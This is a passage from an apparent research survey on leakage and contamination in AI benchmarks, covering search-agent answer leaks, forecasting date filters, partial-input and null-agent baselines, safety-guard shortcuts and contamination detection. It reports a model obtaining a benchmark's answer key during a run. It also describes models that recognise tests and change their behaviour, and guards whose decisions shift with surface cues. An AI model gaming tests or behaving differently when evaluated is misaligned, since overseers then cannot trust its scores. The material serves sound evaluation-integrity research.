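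Training-time contamination cannot explain this, because the model obtained the key during the run. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model did this using the ability that BrowseComp measures. The problem may therefore grow as search agents improve.

The effect on the score was small. In its revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detection method flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions, but only 5 were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

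These counts cover every kind of unintended solution, so they don't measure how often a model identified the test. Rerunning only the flagged answers that were correct can lower a score but not raise it, and some of the lost answers may have failed by chance.

### Searching or confirming

An agent can also do well on a search test because it already knows the answer and uses the web to confirm it. In one experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models answered BrowseComp questions without tools and had four attempts at each. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. Its single-attempt accuracy would be lower, but a test of search should be almost impossible without searching.

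Another experiment kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search. The paper interprets this as evidence that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and abandon correct ones when they find no support. The traces fit this explanation, since more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and were wrong, so they may have misled the agents instead.

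The researchers then built a test of 335 questions that models could not answer from memory. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. All 11 models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones in a separate trial.

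The ranking changed as well. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the 11 on BrowseComp and sixth on the new test. It lost 13.8 points, while Seed 2.0 lost 35.8. (The paper's summary gives the range as 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match its own results table.)

A model's general knowledge is not a leak, since the model may never have seen the test. But in a test of search, that knowledge is still an undeclared input. Publishing the score the model gets without searching beside its main score would show readers how much that knowledge could contribute.

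### Pages from after the cutoff

Forecasting tests often use events whose outcomes are already known, so that evaluators don't have to wait for results. The agent may search only for pages dated before a cutoff, but some of the pages it finds may still reveal the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search engines enforce such a cutoff. The researchers took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, used the day each question opened as its cutoff, and collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

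For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter the figures were 81% and 55%. The researchers identified four causes:

- *Updated pages.* A missile database from 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff, although it listed launches up to 2023.
- *Sidebars.* Beside a 2016 article was a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
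- *Wrong dates.* A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- *Omissions.* A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had started by 2024.

They measured the effect with the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. The drop to 0.108 is close to a worst case, because every one of these questions had a page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the many harmless ones that would normally surround them.

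Even a page that hasn't changed can leak later information through its position in the search results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff in December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions whose answers are already known, can rule out "yes" because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. Restricting web access doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator has to choose questions for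 which every possible outcome would be known by the time of the test.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, tried to separate research from later information with a filter. A language model reads everything the agent's web tools return and removes whatever comes from after the cutoff or reveals the answer. These are the scores, out of 100, on 61 past questions:

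| Model | No web | Filtered web | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.06 | 33.13 | 64.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.78 | 22.80 | 47.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.08 | 27.13 | 60.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.39 | 35.02 | 69.11 |
| GLM-5 | 11.75 | 30.94 | 67.45 |

For GPT-5.4, the filtered web added 18 points and the open web added another 31. Most of the 31 points are probably due to leaks. But the filter is given the correct answer and also removes pages that strongly imply it, so it can block a perceptive article from before the cutoff. Some of the 31 points may therefore come from legitimate evidence.

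### What each remedy costs

Most of the remedies make the test less like ordinary web use, or harder to repeat:

| Policy | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block known copies of the test | Copies on other sites | Small; some useful pages disappear |
| Allow only approved sites | Answers on those sites | The agent no longer has to find or judge its own sources |
| Leave the web open and log every source | Everything, though auditors can find it later | None in realism; someone has to check the logs |
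| Filter pages during the run | Pages that the filter misjudges | Legitimate evidence disappears |
| Search a frozen copy of the web | Answers already in the copy | The copy may lack the evidence |
| Write fresh questions | Little at first, more as copies spread | Constant work; live sites change between runs |

Blocking takes little effort but misses some copies of a benchmark. Many benchmarks contain a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. HLE and GPQA also require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people have uploaded open copies anyway.

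Allow-lists suit tests that run on the evaluators' own websites, where Dong and colleagues recommend them. They suit open-ended research less well, because choosing sources is part of the skill being tested. An allow-list would also not have helped Valyu on PubMedQA, because PubMed is the kind of site an evaluator would approve.

Searching a frozen copy of web pages prevents leaks from later edits, but the search ranking must be frozen too. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an archive of 20.1 million news pages, each captured before 1 July 2026, plus dated versions of Wikipedia articles. Its search tool ranks pages using only statistics from documents before the cutoff. The paper warns that another archive, which orders its frozen pages by live Google results, can still leak later information. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses captured news, because date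 filters in search services such as Brave had let later information through. It adds each day's articles as the simulated date advances.

The main drawback is missing evidence. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, limited to those written before each cutoff. Searching it improved the forecasts of eight models, so retrieval can help without a leak. But it helped only where people on Reddit had discussed the event beforehand, and made forecasts worse where they had only speculated. These results may still overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers selected questions partly by how strongly the archive supported the actual outcome.

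Nobody has established how well such replays predict live performance. Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between their filtered scores and live ones, but the 11 data points came from only five forecasting methods. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) calls for direct validation of frozen replays. *FinForesight* (November 2026) describes the question as open for financial tasks.

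Fresh questions avoid most of these problems but create practical ones. Live sites break. Dong and colleagues audited 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and found that 5 came from tasks broken by things such as dead search engines and checks that block automated visitors. A question set like LiveBrowseComp also becomes less fresh as later models learn its facts and people copy its questions.

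Logging leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so evaluators can combine it with any other policy. *Agent2World* (2025) looked for ten-word sequences shared between the reference solutions and everything its search agent had retrieved, and found none in 50 tasks. This check would miss a paraphrased solution. It also requires the full text of what the agent read, while commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of URLs. If the logs reveal a leak, evaluators can block the page and rerun the question, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp.

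## Can a test be passed without the information it is supposed to require?

BrowseComp is a test of searching, yet MiniMax M2.5 answered many of its questions with no search tool. Evaluators can run the same check on any test that supplies information. They withhold the question, image, passage or tool that the model should need, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score falls to chance. If it stays well above chance, the model is getting answers from something else, such as the wording of the options, a pattern in the dataset, general knowledge or memory of the test. This check differs from closing a run-time leak, which removes something the model should never have had.

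The score that guessing can achieve differs from test to test. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% on average, and with 1,000 questions luck will rarely change that by more than 2.7 points. But if "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions in a yes-or-no test, a program that always answers "yes" gets 60%.

### Missing premises and missing questions

The method became well known through research on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. This should be impossible without the premise, but in 2018 three separate papers reported that models trained only on the hypotheses did better than chance on standard datasets, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). Researchers call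 such a model a *partial-input baseline*.

Partial-input baselines, which see only part of each test item, work because of how people write the items. For example, a paid writer who has to contradict a premise may keep using the same few words. On the SNLI dataset, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports 70.1% accuracy for a model that saw only the hypothesis and 88.3% for one that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

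With current language models, evaluators can skip the training and leave the question out of the prompt. In 11 of 12 cases in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the answer options did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

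A high score from the answer options alone doesn't always mean the questions are bad. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 reasoning traces by hand. In some, the model relied on a superficial cue, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often it used knowledge, for example to infer the missing question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose the right option and 9% where it chose wrongly. A model that can do this knows some science, but it could also have seen the questions in training. The researchers can't rule that out, although none of the inferred questions matched an original word for word.

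Reading the traces can also help evaluators repair a question. One item asked which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

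Another solution is to remove the multiple-choice options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with a reference answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly under this method.

### Image tests without images

Today evaluators often apply the method to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks with the images left out and the questions unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The table shows three of GPT-5.1's results, with figures from two other benchmarks, *VMMU* (2025) and *KMMMU* (2026):

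| Test | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| VMMU (Vietnamese) | Average of several models | 72.7% | 51.5% |
| KMMMU (Korean) | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| KMMMU (Korean) | GPT-5 Mini | 21.3% | 9.8% |

The range of 70% to 80% somewhat overstates the problem because it is a plain ratio of the two scores, which includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so guessing gets 20%. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its score there by the plain ratio. It kept 52% of its score above chance, (43.85 − 20) / (65.5 − 20), which is still a large share.

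The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Evaluators often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than with the question alone on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues compared the two. A check that asks for guesses therefore probably underestimates how well a model can score without the image. The researchers suspect that a model draws on patterns it doesn't use when guessing if it answers as if it had an image, but they have not shown the mechanism. Mentioning the dataset's name also raised scores, which suggests that the models had learned something about these datasets in training.

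A trained baseline can answer more questions without the required information than a prompted one. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on more than half a million questions in the same style, an advantage the others probably lacked. The result shows how much of the test can be answered from the text alone, but not how the other models got their scores.

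Removing the affected questions is difficult. MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 without seeing an image. Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them.

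That rule also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions. The rule tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering. Publishing the scores with and without images side by side keeps all the questions and avoids this bias.

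Some tests do depend on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy on the ordinary version of the questions fell by 34 to 61 points without the images.

A small drop in score when an input is removed can be hard to interpret. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models understand social situations in groups. With only transcripts and metadata, GPT-4o's score fell by just 1.9% on average, and people's scores fell by just 4.0%. The paper calls GPT-4o's result "severe visual blindness", but the images add little even for people who can see them, so a test like this can't show whether a model is able to use images.

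### Shortcuts that need two parts

A low score on a partial input is weaker evidence than a high one, because a shortcut may need two parts of the input at once. Suppose a reading test has 100 items, each with a passage and a yes-or-no question, and its writers followed habits that they were not aware of:

| | Question starts with "Is" | Question starts with "Does" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contains a date | 25 items, all "yes" | 25 items, all "no" |
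| Passage contains no date | 25 items, all "no" | 25 items, all "yes" |

Half the answers are "yes" among the 50 passages with a date, and the same is true of the 50 without one, so the dates don't help a model that sees only the passages. The first word of the question doesn't help by itself either. Both ablations would give 50% and the test would look sound, but a model with the complete input could score 100% by checking for a date and reading the first word of the question.

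Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Together, the two code words identified the label, but neither did alone. A model could therefore solve this version perfectly from the code words, and premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines could not detect them because each saw only one of the two.

They then found a milder case in the real data. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis alone had not. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction, but the training data contained several children smiling at cameras, and the model answered correctly.

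A partial-input baseline that fails rules out only the shortcuts it could have found, so the data may still contain others. Feng and colleagues add that nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance.

### Agents that do nothing

With agents, evaluators can go further and run a *null agent*, a program with no ability to do the task, to see whether it scores above zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on τ-bench, a customer service test that includes airline tasks. Their agent returned only empty responses but passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent based on GPT-4o.

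An agent that does nothing can pass some airline customer service tasks without knowing the airline's rules, because those tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse. According to ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the grader checks the state of the database and looks for certain text in the replies. An agent that does nothing leaves the database as it should be.

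Several capable models have scored below the null agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 airline tasks. Subtracting 38 points would not correct these scores, because a model may fail tasks that the null agent passes, for example by changing a booking it should have left alone. If the null agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks, the 27 that Opus 4.1 passed could include anywhere from 8 to 27 of the other 31. Reporting results on those 31 tasks separately would be clearer.

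Null agents can also expose faulty graders. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes one that only repeated each task's instructions. Some graders in a company-scale benchmark gave it partial credit, and one gave it full marks because the words that grader searched for were already in the instructions. In a similar case from Shao and colleagues, an agent read a book chapter, wrote no summary and got full credit for summarising it.

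When an agent can't earn points by doing nothing, a random agent may be a better check than an idle one. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, ran ten sessions of each task with a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial. The script passed some measures too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. In the revised version, the script passed each measure in fewer than half of its sessions.

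Other crude rules suit other tests. Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the step where a failed agent run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of τ-bench failures have a decisive step that a replay can confirm. In most of the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step, whatever happened in the run, is then almost always right.

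### Answers in the task text

A task's own instructions can contain the solution. For *SWE-Bench+*, an early audit of SWE-bench, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 fixes that a GPT-4 agent had written and that had passed the tests. For 82 of them (33%), the bug report or the comments on it contained the solution, and the paper states that models receive both. One report from the SymPy project included the exact code. Another 78 fixes were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed only because the tests were weak. With both groups removed, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

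Leaked solutions explain less than half of that fall. SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, so the agent's passes fell from 286 to 91. Of the 195 lost passes, 82 had a solution in the text and 78 were due to weak tests. The other 35 seem to be passes that the researchers excluded at the start because no log confirmed them. The paper also gives a corrected rate of 5.49%, which includes those 35. Removing only the 82 passes with leaked solutions would have left a pass rate of 8.9%, and GPT-4 might have solved some of those tasks without the solution.

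The researchers then collected newer bugs whose reports contained no solution, and the agent fixed 0.55% of them. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leak either, because the new bugs may have been harder and were too recent to be in the model's training data. Deleting the solutions from the original reports and rerunning the same tasks would have measured the effect directly.

Whether such text counts as a leak also depends on what the score is meant to show. Jarmak points out that keeping the solutions in may be valid if a company's own bug reports are just as explicit. The solutions are a problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can work out a fix from an ordinary report.

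### Does the model use the shortcut?

A model may not use a shortcut even when one exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether models that look for the error in an agent's run use one. It moves a cue to another step and leaves everything else, including the error, in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, developed a fuller procedure for testing *guards*, models that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. Their audit has three levels:

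1. *Label predictability*: whether a crude rule that sees only the cue can predict the correct labels.
2. *Observational association*: whether the guard blocks more often when the cue is present.
3. *Paired decision sensitivity*: whether the guard's decisions change when the auditor edits the cue but keeps the action the same.

Crude rules did well on all three datasets they audited. In LinuxArena, the average length of an agent's commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.91. (AUC is the chance that a rule ranks a random attack above a random honest run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.836. F1 combines precision and recall:

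F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.718 × 1 / (0.718 + 1) ≈ 0.836.

In AgentDojo-Traj, a rule that memorised the usual label for each tool reached an F1 of 0.901. Its F1 fell to 0.495 on a type of task that was missing from the data it had memorised.

AgentDojo-Traj also has a visible cue, a tag with the word "INFORMATION" around text that came from outside. All 352 unsafe steps contain it, as do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The tagged steps also differed from the untagged ones in their requests and risks, so this gap doesn't show that the tag caused the blocking.

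To test the cause, the researchers took 64 tagged steps, half of them safe, and edited each one. They changed the tag so that it called the text untrusted external content, replaced the tool names with meaningless codes, or did both. As a placebo, they changed only the indentation. Haiku judged every version three times, in mixed order, because it can give different answers to the same input. The measured effect is the average over all steps of

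P(block, edited) − P(block, original).

| Edit | Change in blocking, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 |
| Tools renamed | +11.46 | 2.69 to 20.59 |
| Both | −2.60 | −8.99 to 2.99 |
| Placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to 2.78 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only its false alarms. Its measured accuracy was 73.4% on the original steps, 81.8% with the new tag and 62.0% with the renamed tools. Both effects remained after the researchers subtracted the placebo's effect.

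Other guards reacted much less. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the new tag made no difference on average and the renamed tools added 1 point. However, Luna's block rate had also been 10.5 points higher on tagged safe steps than on untagged ones. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, a model built for this job, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tag changed.

Haiku also may not have been using a shortcut. The new tag states more clearly where the text came from, and a guard might reasonably distrust a tool with a meaningless name. No blinded human reviewers checked that the edits left the right decision unchanged. The experiment does show that changing how the benchmark presents the same actions can raise or lower the same guard's accuracy by about 10 points.

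### Cues that reveal a test

Cues that let a model recognise that it is being tested are an undeclared input if they change its behaviour. They matter most in safety tests, which are meant to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares the problem to the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. The paper cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83.

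A model can recognise a test and still behave normally. To find out whether it does, Ferrara proposes varying one type of cue at a time, such as the prompt's format or hints about who is asking, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

A blog post, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, reports experiments of this kind. It is a weak source, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model. Its author added a note to the prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with the model's behaviour in deployment. In the latest experiment, the note made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse about 6.7 points less often and Qwen3-235B about 5.4 points more often. Four other models showed no clear change.

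The author then tested each claim separately, and none had a significant effect on any model. The results also varied with the prompts. In the first experiment, which used only safety prompts, the same note had changed refusals by 34 points for Opus and 22 for Qwen3. The author first attributed Qwen3's shift to its written remarks about being evaluated, but that explanation did not hold in a new sample.

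The post also compares prompts that people had labelled as either evaluations or ordinary use. Six models refused the evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13 points more often, a significant difference for five of them. But the two sets contained different requests, and safety tests probably include more that a model ought to refuse. A better experiment would present the same request once in the style of a test and once as an ordinary user might write it, with a placebo edit for comparison. It would need to measure each model separately, since Opus and Qwen3 moved in opposite directions.

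## How can one tell whether a model was trained on the test?

Evaluators can't check for training-time contamination by removing the source and rerunning the test, as they can with a file, an image or a web connection. Nobody knows how to cleanly remove one document from a finished model, and training a second model without that document would usually cost too much. Auditors therefore search the training data, if they have it, or look for signs in the model that it was trained on the test.

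The available methods depend on how much access the investigator has. A developer can search its own training data for the test. Anyone who downloads an open model can see the probability it assigns to each word of a text. A customer of a commercial model often sees only its answers.

| Method | Access needed | Sign of training on the test |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | Training data | The questions appear in the data |
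| Canary string | Training data | The test's marker appears in the data |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | Even the least likely words are fairly probable |
| Order test | Token probabilities | The published order of items is more probable than shuffled orders |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and similar unseen items | On average, the test items look more familiar than the unseen ones |
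| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Other examples from the test lower the model's confidence |
| ConStat | Scores | The model does better than its results on similar tests predict |
| Elicited recall | Answers | The model reproduces details that nobody gave it |

No method detects every kind of contamination. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result about one method and one level of access, not as evidence that the training data were clean.

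### Searching the training data

An *n-gram search* cuts each test question into short strings and looks for them in the training data, which is difficult because there is so much text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text that can be searched in seconds to count how often a string occurs. The index covers two public training sets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three web crawls that Common Crawl made in early 2025. Common Crawl supplies much of the text that developers train on.

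For each question, they take every 50-character string that starts at a new word and calculate

η = (strings that occur in the corpus at least once) / (all strings in the question).

η is the share of a question's strings that occur in the corpus. A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. If 34 of a question's 40 strings occur in the corpus, η is 85%, so the question is dirty. The search excludes answers because an answer may be a single number that is common throughout the corpus.

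These are the shares of dirty items in some well-known tests:

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
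| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 10.9% appeared without an answer. About 1% were coincidences, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in an unrelated dialogue. The SQuAD figure is harder to interpret. For reading tests the search covers the passage, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the corpus contains the Wikipedia article.

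The rates can change sharply from one crawl to the next. The project's running bulletin, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists GSM8K at 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The middle crawl probably picked up a few pages that each held a large part of the test. A developer's training data could therefore contain most of GSM8K or very little of it, depending on whether it included that crawl unfiltered.

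The *exposed fraction* is the share of a benchmark's items that a model saw in training. An auditor can estimate it by search only for models trained on the text searched, such as Pythia, a family of open research models trained on the Pile. For most commercial models, the rates above show what the developer could have collected, and nobody outside the company knows what it kept in the training data.

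Exact search also misses reworded questions. One GSM8K problem begins "Ten adults went to a ball game with eleven children" and asks for the price of a child's ticket. Suppose a website has a version about "a group of eleven kids and ten grown-ups" with the same prices. The two might share no 50-character string, so η would be 0%, even though a model that had learned one could answer the other. Even a difference in capitalization breaks a match. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, cite a 2023 study showing that removing n-gram matches from training data leaves paraphrases and translations behind. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) also lists translations among the forms that such matching has trouble catching.

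Searching for a benchmark's canary string is much simpler, because every file carries the same long random marker. OpenAI recommends that developers filter their training data strictly for such strings, and that publishers protect their tests with passwords. Outsiders can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. Nobody could guess it, so a correct completion shows that the model saw the string in training, though it may have seen it in a discussion of canary strings rather than in the test itself.

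The method fails on copies that have lost the marker, and it can't protect a test made from text that was already public. The bug fixes in SWE-bench, for example, were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so the originals have no marker.

### Min-K%

An auditor who lacks the training data can still examine the probabilities the model assigns to the test's text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the texts it was trained on. But clichés and simple sentences also get high probabilities, even when they weren't in the training data, so a high average probability is weak evidence that the model was trained on the test.

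Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, look only at the least likely tokens. They assume that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their measure is

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and *E* is the number of those tokens. They use *k* = 20, which worked best in a small trial.

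Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. Their logarithms are −4.61 and −3.22, and the score is the average, −3.91. If the model had been trained on the sentence, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of −1.41. The auditor chooses a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as part of the training data.

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. Min-K% distinguished the two groups with an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a measure based on all tokens. But the old and new pages also differ in subject and style, and Maini, Jia and colleagues found in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) that the method performed close to chance when both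 groups came from the same period.

According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they consist of common words. Paraphrasing also makes detection harder. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the average AUC for short texts fell from 0.623 for the original wording to 0.581 for paraphrases.

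### Does the model prefer the published order?

Benchmarks are usually published as files with the items in a fixed order. A model that was not trained on the file should not tend to assign that order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that was trained on it may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

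The simple version compares the probability of the whole file in its published order with its probability in *m* random orders. If *b* of the random orders are more probable than the published one, then

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 99 random orders is more probable under the model than the published one, *p* is 1/100. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result once in 100 tries. With *m* random orders, *p* can never go below 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence would require a very large number of them.

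The researchers therefore prefer a version that cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block *i*, they calculate

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders),

and a *t*-test then checks whether the average of all *s*ᵢ is above zero. A file of 1,000 questions might give 50 blocks of 20. No single block has to show a strong preference, provided that enough of them lean the same way.

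To test the method on known contamination, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia and ten test sets, varying the number of copies of each set. The method flagged all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with *p*-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once. They then checked five existing models and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy. Excluding MMLU, which they analysed separately, they ran 35 tests, and the probability of at least one *p*-value that low by chance is about 3%.

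The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the items are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's makers assembled the file. If they sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, a capable model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file. Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU, which consists of 57 files. Their test flagged 14 of the files for models that could not have been trained on MMLU, so they dropped those files. They ask publishers to shuffle each benchmark before release and to state that it was shuffled.

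The opposite error is also possible. If a developer's software shuffled the individual questions before training, the model could have seen them all without learning their published order.

### Pooling weak signals

*Dataset inference* is a way around the weakness of methods like Min-K% on single texts. Maini and colleagues ask whether a whole set of texts looks more familiar to the model than a comparable set that it can't have seen:

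1. The auditor collects the suspected texts and a set of unseen texts of the same kind, and splits each set into halves A and B.
2. For every text, the auditor calculates several familiarity scores, including Min-K%.
3. Using the A halves, a simple linear model learns which scores best separate suspected texts from unseen ones.
4. The auditor applies this combination to the B halves and uses a *t*-test to check whether the suspected texts look more familiar on average.

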